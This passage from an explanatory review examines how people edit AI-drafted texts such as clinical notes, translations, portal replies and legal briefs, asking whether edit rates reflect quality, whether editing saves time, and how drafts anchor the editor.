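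They had expected forecasters to change only what was wrong, so that the edits would list the program's mistakes. By 2005 they had concluded that many edits did not correct mistakes. For example, the program always used "easing" for a falling wind, and three forecasters usually changed it to "decreasing". Some forecasters liked to end a sentence with "by midnight", and others deleted it.

Forecasters edited 28% of the phrases overall, but individual rates ranged from 4% to 93%. The forecaster who edited 93% was one of the most experienced and took pride in well-crafted forecasts. A manager who saw only one of these two forecasters' edits would have thought the program either useless or nearly perfect, depending on which forecaster it was.

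The developers also found that one decision could produce several edits. In one draft, the wind strengthened and changed direction by midday, then strengthened again by midnight. The forecaster cut the midday phrase, apparently because the rig's crew only needed to know that the wind would keep rising. That phrase had included the new wind direction, so the forecaster had to add the direction to the next phrase and remove the word "then".

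These forecasters could check every number in the draft against its source, the table of predicted weather, but they had to decide for themselves which changes in the wind were worth mentioning. A clinician who edits a hospital course has the same freedom to choose what to include, and works from a chart far longer than a weather table.

### Summaries and hospital courses

Lai and colleagues directly tested the link between quality and editing. Of their 72 participants, 48 received summaries of news articles or Reddit posts to edit, and the other 24 wrote their own. A separate group rated the summaries. If people edited bad summaries more than good ones, the correlation between quality rating and edit distance would be strongly negative. It was −0.2 for news and −0.05 for Reddit, which is close to zero.

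The participants' comments help explain this. One disliked the casual style of the Reddit summaries and rewrote all of them. Another admitted to deferring to the summaries, changing a few things but adding nothing major. Such habits can outweigh any effect of quality on the edit rate. They did so in the experiment by Moramarco and colleagues, where one physician rewrote drafts that another would have left alone. The summaries were also only a sentence or two long, so rewording one clause could change a large share of the text. Edit rates might reflect quality somewhat better in longer documents.

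*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared edits to model-written and physician-written hospital courses for 100 admissions at New York University's hospitals. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without knowing which one the model had written. They had ten minutes to read the patient's chart and three minutes to improve each version. Their instructions were to make the text complete, concise, easy to follow and free of fabrications.

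| | Model-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the draft, in words | 282 | 226 |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed in total | 617 | 782 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |

Small and colleagues conclude from the lower edit rate that the model's drafts were better, and prediction 5 relies on the same reasoning. But part of the gap arises because the model's drafts were about 25% longer, and the same amount of rewriting makes up a smaller share of a longer text. The total number of characters changed did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

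Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions, again without knowing who had written the originals, and judged the model-based texts more complete. This fits the table, which shows that residents had to add much less to those texts, so the edit rate reflected one kind of quality, completeness.

The model-based texts, which residents had edited less, came out slightly worse on fabrication, the kind of error that hospitals worry about most. In 129 of the 200 comparisons, the doctors saw no difference in fabrication. In 52 they thought the physician-based text had less of it, usually by a little, and in 19 they preferred the model-based text on this point.

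This could be because the model's drafts contained more fabrications or because the residents caught a smaller share of them. These explanations correspond to two terms of the formula, but the study can't separate them because the senior doctors rated only the edited texts.

The drafts came from 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models could not process a whole chart at once, so the software gave them summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need these summaries and should make fewer such errors. The three-minute limit may also have been too tight, as the researchers admit, and have left more errors in both kinds of text. But busy doctors do edit under time pressure, and a low edit rate is least informative when the reviewer has had no time to check the draft.

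Small and colleagues also tried to measure how much the edits changed the meaning, using the same kind of similarity score that Parambath and colleagues used to link summaries to charts. By this measure, residents changed 2.4% of the meaning of the model's drafts and 4.9% of the physicians'. The score can show that a note about pneumonia is closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement, but it would probably barely change if an edit replaced "three days" with "five days".

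### Clinic notes

O'Kane and colleagues found that few studies of ambient scribes measure the burden of editing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measures it in a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. The scribe's vendor supplied edit rates for 960 of these notes. The edit rate was the number of words added, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the final note.

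Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. This range is about as wide as the weather forecasters', even though all the drafts came from the same product.

The median has at least two possible explanations. A physician who changed 1.9% of the words might have had excellent drafts or might hardly have read them. Many drafts may have needed little work, since physicians who assessed 356 of them for errors reported no concerns about 68%. But 18% had an omission, 11.5% contained a fabrication, and 5.3% had an error that could have seriously harmed a patient if left uncorrected. Taylor and colleagues did not check whether such errors survived in the signed notes.

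The ear, nose and throat specialists are the clearest counterexample to prediction 5. They assessed 26 drafts, found nothing unsafe in them and gave every one a perfect score, which no other specialty with more than a handful of notes did. Yet their median edit rate was the highest of any specialty, at 34.4%, compared with 8.3% in family practice. However, there were only three of these specialists, edit rates were recorded for only 21 of their notes, and the drafts they assessed may not be the ones with recorded edit rates.

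The physicians may have wanted shorter notes. One clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy", and several others condensed them. The vendor's formula divides the amount of editing by the length of the final note, so cutting text raises the edit rate steeply. A physician whose only edit is to delete two fifths of every draft has a rate of 67%, close to the highest average in the pilot.

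What the edits changed is more informative than how many there were. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders categorized 713 edits from 200 notes, which 73 clinicians had written with two AI scribes. An edit could belong to more than one category. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Swaps between everyday and medical terms came up in only 7.2%, changes in how certain a statement sounded in 4.1%, and changes in politeness or warmth in 3.1%.

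This seems to support prediction 5, because clinicians mostly edited medical content, not style. Some edits clearly corrected errors. One draft had a patient taking "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the clinician changed the dose to 500 mg. But an edit to medical content doesn't have to fix an error. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail to a true statement, and changing "Lexapro" to "escitalopram" replaces a brand name with the generic name of the same drug.

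The researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the finished notes were correct, so they can't say how many of the 713 edits corrected errors. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. An error that a clinician left in, however serious, would not appear in the count.

A legal brief can be written in even more acceptable ways. Suppose a senior lawyer decides that the hospital should argue about the cause of the bleeding instead of the two-year limit, and replaces most of the draft. The edit rate might be 80% even if every sentence of the original was accurate. In another brief, the lawyer might delete a single invented case, changing perhaps ten words in several thousand. The second draft has a far better edit rate, but filing it unedited could have led to a court sanction, while filing the first unedited would only have weakened the argument.

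### What edit rates can still show

Edit rates are a reasonable measure of effort. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) had four accounting experts each edit the same 200 model-written answers and timed them. Editing time had a correlation of 0.68 with Levenshtein distance and 0.42 with the word-based count behind HTER. The correlation reached 0.81 with a measure that treats a moved or pasted passage as a single piece of text, when it also took account of the reference answers the experts could copy from. Edit rates can therefore give a hospital a fair idea of which drafts cause its staff the most rewriting.

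Edits from many people can also reveal faults that a model repeats. The developers of the weather program learned that it overused "then" and often reported wind changes that forecasters considered too small to mention. One person's edits might only reflect personal taste, but when many people independently make the same change, the draft is the more likely cause. In the notes that Guo, Hu and colleagues studied, clinicians in different specialties kept softening statements that sounded too certain, for example by changing "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious" disease. A vendor could use that pattern to improve its product, but it would learn nothing about errors that everyone overlooks.

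A long run of unedited drafts is also a useful signal. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the assessed drafts contained a potentially serious error. If that rate applied to all drafts and the errors were spread at random, the chance that 20 drafts in a row had no such error would be about 34%, so a physician who left 20 in a row unedited might have been right to. For 100 drafts the chance would be about 0.4%, so a physician who signed 100 without changing a word would almost certainly have signed at least one with a potentially serious error. If a better model made fewer of these errors, it would take a longer run to reach the same conclusion.

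Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring both heavily edited and unedited notes over time, to spot changes in how carefully physicians review. This compares each physician with their own past rather than with colleagues who have different tastes. A physician whose edit rate falls from 15% to 3% in six months has changed their habits or is getting different drafts. If the vendor updated the model during those months, the edit rate can't show which of these caused the drop.

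Two checks would make edit rates easier to interpret. The developers of the weather program wished they had started by giving all the forecasters the same drafts to edit, which would have shown how much each forecaster changes regardless of the draft. Hospitals and law firms could do this with a few dozen documents. They could also have someone check a random sample of finished texts against the recording, the chart or the cited cases. If a physician's edit rate has dropped and the sampled notes contain no more errors than before, the drafts have probably improved, whereas more errors probably mean that the physician has stopped reading the drafts closely.

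## Length, checking time and whether editing saves work

An edit rate can't show whether a draft saved time. A physician who changes three words of a portal reply may have spent two minutes comparing it with the chart or five seconds skimming it.

Prediction 1 was that editing a draft is faster than writing the text from scratch. There is fairly good evidence for this in translation. For clinicians and lawyers, whether editing is faster depends on how long each statement takes to check and whether they check it.

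### How much time post-editing saves

*A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) reports an early trial at Autodesk, a software company that translates its products into up to 20 languages. For two days, twelve translators worked from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish, translating some texts from scratch and post-editing machine drafts of others. The drafts came from a statistical engine trained on the company's earlier translations, and software recorded the time spent on each sentence.

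The researchers discarded one translator's work. The other eleven all worked faster with a draft, translating 20% to 131% more words per hour. The average gain was 74%, or 43% less time. Autodesk's quality team checked samples without knowing which were post-edited, and found fewer mistakes in the post-edited ones.

About two thirds of the time saved came from shorter pauses for reading, thinking and looking things up. When translating from scratch, the translators spent only 19% of their time typing and the rest on these pauses. A draft cut typing time by 70% and pause time by 31%, but the pauses had taken up much more time to begin with. A draft therefore has to reduce the thinking required to save much time, and checking it adds some thinking back.

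Long sentences were harder to post-edit. For sentences of up to 35 words, translating took about 12 seconds plus 4.6 seconds per word, and post-editing took 3 seconds plus 3 seconds per word. By these formulas, post-editing saves 44% of the time on a 10-word sentence and 39% on a 30-word one. Very long sentences slowed post-editing more than they slowed translation, though the test contained few of them. Some translators believed they lost time post-editing long sentences, but the logs didn't support this.

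Neural engines gave less uniform results in *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a small trial with four in-house translators of banking and finance texts. Three were faster with machine drafts than with a translation memory alone, and the fourth was 8% slower. In the more recent experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the fastest translators into Dutch processed more than 300 characters of source text a minute, or roughly 3,000 words an hour, compared with a top speed of about 1,800 at Autodesk. But nobody in the newer experiment translated from scratch, so it can't show how much time the drafts saved.

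No published trial seems to have compared the time translators take to edit a language model's output with the time they take to translate from scratch. The literary translators described earlier took about half as long to edit GPT-4's drafts as GPT-3.5's, so better drafts probably take less time to edit. Translators already saved time by editing the output of the cruder engines of 2010, so it would be surprising if they saved none now.

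### The cost of a review

The time a review takes has three parts:

Review time = reading time + (number of claims × time to check each claim) + repair time

Reading time is the time spent reading the draft and any reference material used to check it for omissions. Repair time is the time spent making changes. Editing saves work only if reading and repair together take less time than writing the text from scratch.

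The table applies this to three documents. The two totals for the translation come from Plitt and Masselot's formulas for 15-word sentences, and all the other inputs are assumptions.

| | Translation, 20 segments | Hospital course, 280 words | Brief, 30 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the draft | 2 min | 2 min | 25 min |
| Looking for omissions | part of each check | 15 min in the chart | 60 min of legal research |
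| Claims to check | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Time per check | 18 sec | 20 sec | 8 min |
| All checks | 6 min | 8 min | 240 min |
| Repairs | 8 min | 4 min | 60 min |
| **Review time** | **16 min** | **29 min** | **385 min** |
| **Writing from scratch** | **27 min** | **30 min** | **720 min** |
| Time saved | 41% | 3% | 47% |

The hospital course is the shortest of the three, but drafting it with AI saves almost no time. A doctor who writes one from scratch spends perhaps half the time reading the chart, and a doctor who reviews a draft properly has to read the chart too. With a draft, the doctor avoids the writing but has 24 checks to make. If the doctor already knows the patient and doesn't need to reread the chart, review takes 14 minutes, but writing from scratch takes only about 15.

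The brief saves more because so much of the 12 hours goes into finding cases and building the argument. This result depends on the eight minutes allowed for each citation. The longest a check can take before the saving disappears is:

Break-even time per check = (writing time − reading time − repair time) ÷ number of claims

That is about 19 minutes for the brief, 51 seconds for the translation and 22.5 seconds for the hospital course, so one hard-to-find lab result could wipe out the doctor's saving. The example ignores the brief's uncited statements of fact, which the lawyer would also need to check against the evidence.

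Suppose another lawyer reads the same draft once, spends 15 minutes polishing the style and looks nothing up. The whole job takes 40 minutes and saves 94% of the writing time, about twice as much as the careful lawyer saved. A firm that compared the two only on speed would wrongly favor the lawyer who looked nothing up.

### Efficient review or skipped checks

A large time saving can therefore mean that the checks were quick or that the reviewer skipped them. It can be hard to tell which, as an experiment by Norkute and colleagues, described by Nielsen and colleagues, shows. Two legally trained employees reviewed one-sentence AI summaries of legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Reviews took 148 seconds on average, but 83 seconds when the software highlighted the words in the complaint that had most influenced the summary.

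The highlights may have helped the employees find the passages they needed faster. But the employees also said the highlights made them trust the summaries more, so they may have read less of the complaint. The times fit both explanations. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to plant errors in some summaries and see whether the employees caught as many with the highlights as without them.

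Software logs could help where nobody can plant errors. If a doctor signs a hospital course with 24 claims after 40 seconds without opening the chart, skill cannot explain the speed. Review time should also rise with the number of claims. A lawyer who spends about as long on briefs with 40 citations as on briefs with ten is probably not looking up most of the citations. Logs are better evidence that a check was skipped than that it was done, because a reviewer can open a chart without reading it.

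A long review doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful either. A slow reviewer may be rewriting sentences that were already fine, as some of the clinicians and weather forecasters in the previous section did.

### Portal replies

Portal replies leave little time to save. In the 2023 trial at the University of California, San Diego, physicians typically took about 70 seconds to write a reply before they had AI drafts. If checking one drug in the chart takes 30 seconds, that check uses up almost half of the time a draft could save.

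Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report on that trial in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. They gave 25 physicians drafts immediately and another 27 after three weeks, and also compared them with 70 of the physicians' colleagues who had no drafts. They used the record system's logs to measure read time, from selecting a message to starting a reply, and reply time, from starting the reply to sending it.

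When drafts were available, physicians spent 21.8% more time reading. They spent 5.9% less time replying, which could have been chance, and their replies were 17.9% longer. For a physician who used to read for 26 seconds and write for 70, that is about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing. Some drafts saved little work. In one case, the draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for a patient's elbow pain, and the physician kept its first sentence and replaced the rest with advice to come in for an examination first.

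A later study of 75 health professionals in New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), found that drafts shortened turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds a message according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the professionals used a draft for only 19.4% of their replies, and the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

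On these figures, about 20 of every 100 messages get a reply and four of those replies start from a draft, which saves roughly 80 seconds in total. If staff glance at each of the 96 unused drafts for one second, they spend 96 seconds, more than the drafts saved. The researchers couldn't tell how often people read the drafts they didn't use, but estimated that reading one adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone.

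The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The San Diego trial measured what happened when physicians had drafts available, whether or not they used them, so its result includes the time they lost on bad drafts. The New York study compared replies that started from a draft with replies that didn't. Staff presumably chose drafts that looked good, often for easy messages that would have been quick to answer anyway, so the 7% figure may overstate the benefit.

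The time saved also depends on who writes the replies. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025), a pilot with 323 people in 13 specialties, reports that using a draft saved an average of 13 seconds. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only three. The abstract doesn't explain the gap, but support staff probably handle more questions about appointments and paperwork, which need less checking.

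Studies that rely on clinicians' reports about time tend to have more favorable results than studies that measure it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies. In one, more than 90% of nurses believed that the drafts made them more efficient. In another, at Stanford, the logs showed no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing, yet their scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. Starting from a kind, complete paragraph may be less tiring than starting from a blank box, even if it takes just as long.

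### What the Dartmouth study measured

The largest recent study of portal replies seems at first much less encouraging. Researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations and reported that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves, according to the Dartmouth news article *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) doesn't show whether editing saves work, because no clinician edited a draft and nobody measured editing time. It used 144,000 of its 146,000 conversations to train the models. The tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages, each message paired with a reply that a clinician had written without a draft.

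The researchers inferred the amount of editing from the text. A language model compared each draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the reply. The best models would have reduced the clinician's edits by 25% to 26%. Using one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician would have reduced them by 24%.

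If a colleague's reply needs just as much editing as a model's, most of the edits can't be corrections of machine errors. Clinicians answer the same message differently, and the comparison counts every difference as work, even though a clinician editing a draft would probably accept many sentences they wouldn't have written. Snover and colleagues designed HTER to avoid the same problem in translation.

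The study is more useful on what the drafts contain. The best commercial model's drafts covered 43% of what the clinician had written, while a colleague's reply covered 25%. But only 20% of the model's draft matched anything in the clinician's reply, so a clinician who wanted exactly their own answer would have to delete the other 80%. The extra text takes time to read and, if the clinician keeps it, to check.

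The drafts also gave answers where they should have included questions for the patient. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training included such questions. When a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, one draft suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A physician can delete the dietary advice in a second, but has to think of the pregnancy question without help from the draft.

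Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will have a substantial benefit once physicians edit less than 30% of them. That threshold accounts only for editing time, and checking a draft that needs no edits can still take longer than writing from scratch would take. The Dartmouth paper leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

Newer drafts may well need less repair. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts from two systems that a hospital had set up itself as more complete than those from Epic, the record system's vendor, and expected to edit them less. The study covered 51 selected messages and did not measure working time. How doctors edit may matter too. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found that eye doctors had less work when they told the model what to change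 than when they edited the draft themselves, but that instructing the model introduced errors.

### Law students with AI tools

In law, the best evidence on speed comes from students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

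Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. According to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*, 127 upper-level students did six tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. This time both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

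Those percentages combine quality and speed, so they are not time savings. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the trial's registration, defines productivity as the quality score divided by minutes spent. Law professors scored quality from 1 to 7, and the students reported their own minutes. If quality stayed the same, a 140% gain would mean 58% less time. If the score also rose from 4 to 5, the same gain would mean 48% less time. Two students can also have the same productivity when one does better work and the other rushes.

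The fabrications help to show whether students gained speed by skipping checks. Work from the Vincent group contained about as many as work done without AI, so those students don't seem to have gained speed by letting invented material through. Students with o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also handed in some fabrications, so at least part of their speed came with skipped or poor checks. Both tools are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current products, but a trial of any newer tool would also need to count fabrications.

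The students' task was also broader than editing. They could use the tools to research, plan and draft, and nobody gave them a finished memo to review. The trial measured whether AI helps people produce legal work, which matters more to a law firm than whether editing is quick, but it doesn't show how long a proper review takes.

Nielsen and colleagues tested a narrower kind of help with 206 law students, who had to find particular passages in a legal complaint and judge how good the complaint was. Each student saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30% without lowering any measure of quality. A summary alone made no difference, and students with both were slower than those with only highlighting, though still faster than those with no help.

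In the formula, highlighting shortens each check because it takes the reader to the right passage. A summary adds reading, and someone who needs a particular passage must still find it. A lawyer reviewing a long brief might therefore save more time with help finding the right paragraph of a cited opinion than with a summary of the opinion. However, longer summaries might do better than single sentences, and finding passages is a task that suits highlighting.

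### Whole documents and single segments

Longer documents contain more words and more claims, and they can also contain errors that no single sentence reveals. These errors depend partly on how the software displays the text.

Läubli and colleagues tested this with 20 professional translators, using German versions of English news articles. In one task, the translators had to say whether a text contained missing words, repeated words, a nonsense sentence or no error. When the software put each sentence in its own box, correct answers took about two minutes. With continuous text they took about two and a half. Accuracy was the same, roughly two thirds. (Translators recognized 89% of the texts with a nonsense sentence but only 62% of those with missing words, which fits prediction 3.)

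In another task, the researchers planted errors that made sense within their own sentence. One article described an apartment, which takes the pronoun *es* in German, and the researchers changed *es* to *sie*. Only someone who remembered the noun in the previous sentence could spot the error. Translators corrected 57% to 58% of such pronouns in continuous text, compared with 38% to 48% in separate boxes. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The display made no clear difference for names that no longer matched the rest of the article.

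Separate boxes therefore seem to speed up work within a sentence, while continuous text may help with links between sentences. In a later classroom study, *Effects of Translator–Computer Interaction Mode and Educational Levels on Textual Coherence Quality*, Liu, Xiao and Halverson (2026) had 52 students translate or revise short Chinese texts, some split into sentences and some into paragraphs. The split affected only how severe the coherence errors were, and the effect differed between bachelor's and master's students.

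Even when people see the whole document, they may not use it. In *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021), evaluators took 68% longer with full context but went back and changed only 1.9% of their scores. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), evaluators marked an average of 2.37 errors in documents that the researchers had deliberately made incoherent, 2.31 in coherent documents and 2.36 in isolated segments. Translators may pay more attention to context than evaluators do, because they have to fix the translation and not just score it. But a doctor who sees a whole discharge summary on one screen may still read it as separate sentences.

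### Why a short draft can take longer to check

Length alone increases review time roughly in proportion. A user manual with 200 independent instructions takes about ten times as long to post-edit as one with 20, because each instruction has its own source segment and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Three things that often come with length make review time grow faster than the document does.

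Errors can be spread across sections. Suppose the medication list in a discharge summary gives Monday as the day to restart the patient's blood thinner, and the follow-up plan gives Thursday as the day for the surgeon to remove the wound drain. If the drain has to come out before the patient restarts the drug, the summary is dangerous, but each statement could match an entry in the chart. A reviewer who checks one claim at a time would pass both.

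Longer texts are also harder to check for contradictions. A text with 24 claims has 276 pairs of claims that could conflict, and one twice as long, with 48 claims, has 1,128, about four times as many. Reviewers rely on memory rather than comparing every pair. Remembering the earlier claims is easy in a portal reply and hard in a 40-page brief.

The third is condensation. The hospital course in the table has fewer words than the translation but takes almost twice as long to review, because the model condensed a whole chart into 280 words.

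Wordiness also adds work, though apparently less. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes and patient messages after either an AI system called g-AMIE or another clinician had questioned the patient. They took slightly longer to review the AI system's work, probably because its notes were wordier, and they often shortened those notes. Reviewing the system's work still took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full consultation by text in an earlier study.

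None of these studies varied length alone, so we don't know how much each factor contributes. Asking a vendor for shorter drafts could help with portal replies, where the extra sentences are mostly padding, but it would help less with a hospital course. Cutting the draft in the table from 280 words to 140 would save about a minute of reading and four minutes of checks, but the doctor would still need 15 minutes with the chart and would have more omissions to consider.

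## How the draft steers the person editing it

Even with a short draft, an open chart and plenty of time, a doctor may sign a text they would never have written alone. The cause is anchoring, the draft's influence on the person editing it. Anchoring is also the reason for prediction 2, that the final text stays close to the draft. Prediction 3 is closely related: reviewers miss fluent errors more often than awkward ones, because they have no reason to stop at a sentence that reads well.

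An edited text may resemble the draft because the draft anchored the editor or because the draft was right. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know what the person would have written without the draft, or give different people different drafts of the same text.

### Wording that survives editing

Translation researchers call the traces that a machine leaves in an edited text "post-editese". Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for them in three collections of texts that included raw machine output, post-edited versions and human translations from scratch. One of the measures was vocabulary:

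Type-token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

The raw output had a lower ratio than the human translations in all six comparisons, by 3% to 11%. The post-edited texts were in between, 1% to 5% below the human ones. Toral attributes this to engines favoring the most common translation of a word and editors restoring only some of the variety. Post-edited texts also kept more of the source language's grammatical patterns than human translations did.

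These comparisons have flaws. In two of the three collections, the editors were told to edit lightly, so they were expected to keep much of the machine's wording. One of those two also compared professional editors with translators who may have been volunteers. In the other, the human translators worked from a Czech original that the engines were not given. The third collection, of Chinese news translated into English, used professionals and full post-editing. The ratio there was still 4.8% lower, so light editing can't be the whole explanation.

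Other researchers have failed to find post-editese. Toral describes a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a program using 55 linguistic features could tell post-edited Dutch news from human translations. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) reports that later results also conflict, sometimes within one study.

Their own experiment is a cleaner test of anchoring because only the draft varied. They had GPT-5 translate a 594-word British editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation, and the other also asked for varied vocabulary and natural French without phrasing copied from English. Twelve master's students in translation each received one of the drafts at random and had 110 minutes to edit it fully.

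The drafts had type-token ratios of 0.506 and 0.534. After editing, the averages were 0.503 and 0.530, so almost all of the difference in vocabulary variety remained. The differences in sentence structure were no longer statistically significant, perhaps because students rewrote the most English-looking sentences in the plainer draft. But with six students per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

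*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that human editors were more likely to revise translated segments that followed the source closely, but the correlation was only 0.03.

Readers don't always mind post-edited text. In one study that Toral cites, 63% preferred a human translation of a software manual to a post-edited one, although they rated the post-edited version as more accurate. In another, 49% of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada preferred post-edited library information and 42% preferred the human translation. For a manual, a slightly narrower vocabulary seems acceptable if the translation is faster.

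### Fluent drafts and missed errors

Scourneau and De Faria Pires also counted errors. Two annotators with long professional experience marked the errors in both drafts, then checked what each student had done about them. The table shows averages per student, combining the two annotators' counts.

| | Plainer draft | More idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Share left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
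| Share fully corrected | 30.6% | 15.2% |
| Errors left untouched | 15 | 17 |
| All problems in the finished text, including new ones | 27 | 22 |

The idiomatic draft had seven fewer errors, yet students who edited it left slightly more errors untouched, as prediction 3 suggests. But their finished texts had fewer problems overall, mainly because they made fewer failed corrections and introduced fewer new errors. The annotators considered some errors in the idiomatic draft more serious, so a simple error count may make that draft look better than it was.

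One error involved a war that had "horrified European populations". The plainer draft kept the whole phrase. The idiomatic one said the war had deeply shocked "public opinion", which is natural French but leaves out "European", and three of the six students didn't put the word back.

That example also shows a weakness of the experiment. The two drafts contained different errors, and those in the idiomatic draft may have been harder to find in any style. Ruling this out would require planting the same errors in both drafts. The students were also new to post-editing, and their results varied a lot. By one annotator's count, one student with the plainer draft missed 81% of the errors, a higher share than most students with the idiomatic draft missed.

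One possible explanation is that editors trust fluent text too much. Another is that an idiomatic translation is harder to compare with its source. A missing word is easy to notice when the French follows the English phrase by phrase, but harder to notice when the sentence has been reworded. If the second explanation is the main one, the finding applies less directly to clinical notes and briefs, which never follow their reference material phrase by phrase.

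Two results described earlier support the same conclusion without that complication. In the dictation study, reviewers left wrong numbers uncorrected more often than nonsense phrases. In the experiment by Läubli and colleagues, translators recognized nonsense sentences more reliably than missing words.

Editors may also be less alert to errors in text that sounds as if a colleague wrote it. In *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), linguists post-edited German translations by professionals and by GPT-4. They changed 68% of the machine's segments and 35% of the professionals', although independent raters had found the professionals' translations worse. The researchers suggest that errors are harder to spot in familiar patterns than in unfamiliar ones. If so, the errors that remain will be harder to notice as models write more like people.

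More suspicious editing can also spoil correct passages. The language-technology specialists studied by Minder and colleagues missed fewer errors than the translators did, but they spoiled 33 correct passages to the translators' 26, a difference that could be due to chance. The specialists still did much better overall, but their advantage would shrink with a draft that had few errors and many correct sentences.

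### Doctors who keep the draft

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, compared what the same doctors wrote with and without a draft. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases at a hospital in Seoul. After an hour's break, they received the same cases in a different order, each with a draft to edit. The drafts came from a small model that the researchers had trained on the department's cases.

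The researchers then measured how much wording the edited notes shared with the drafts and with the physicians' own versions of the same notes, written a short time before. They used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same text). The edited notes averaged 0.83 with the drafts and 0.69 with the physicians' own versions. Most physicians' edited notes were closer to the drafts, but one physician's were closer to their own versions (0.59) than to the drafts (0.54).

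The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0 with the drafts. Everyone used the drafts in the second round, so some of that saving may have come from having seen the cases before.

An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it. This is reassuring, but a single error can't establish a detection rate, and an invented procedure is probably easier to notice than a wrong dose. The audit also found six omissions. The same item was missing from 21 of the 36 corresponding notes that physicians had written from scratch, so Song and colleagues think most of the omitted details were unimportant.

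Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| | Written from scratch | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The drafts were more correct than the physicians' own notes, and the edited notes fell between the two, about 70% of the way toward the drafts. In effect, the physicians moved the drafts part of the way back toward what they would have written themselves.

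That result is fragile. The raters agreed with one another least on correctness, and they saw each draft six times, alongside six physicians' notes. When the researchers counted only the first viewing, the edited notes and the drafts no longer differed significantly on correctness. It is safer to conclude only that editing didn't make the notes more correct on average.

Unlike discharge notes, which mostly record what happened, replies to patients give advice. Sharma and colleagues gave nine eye doctors in India 144 common questions about cataract surgery, without details of any particular patient. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change.

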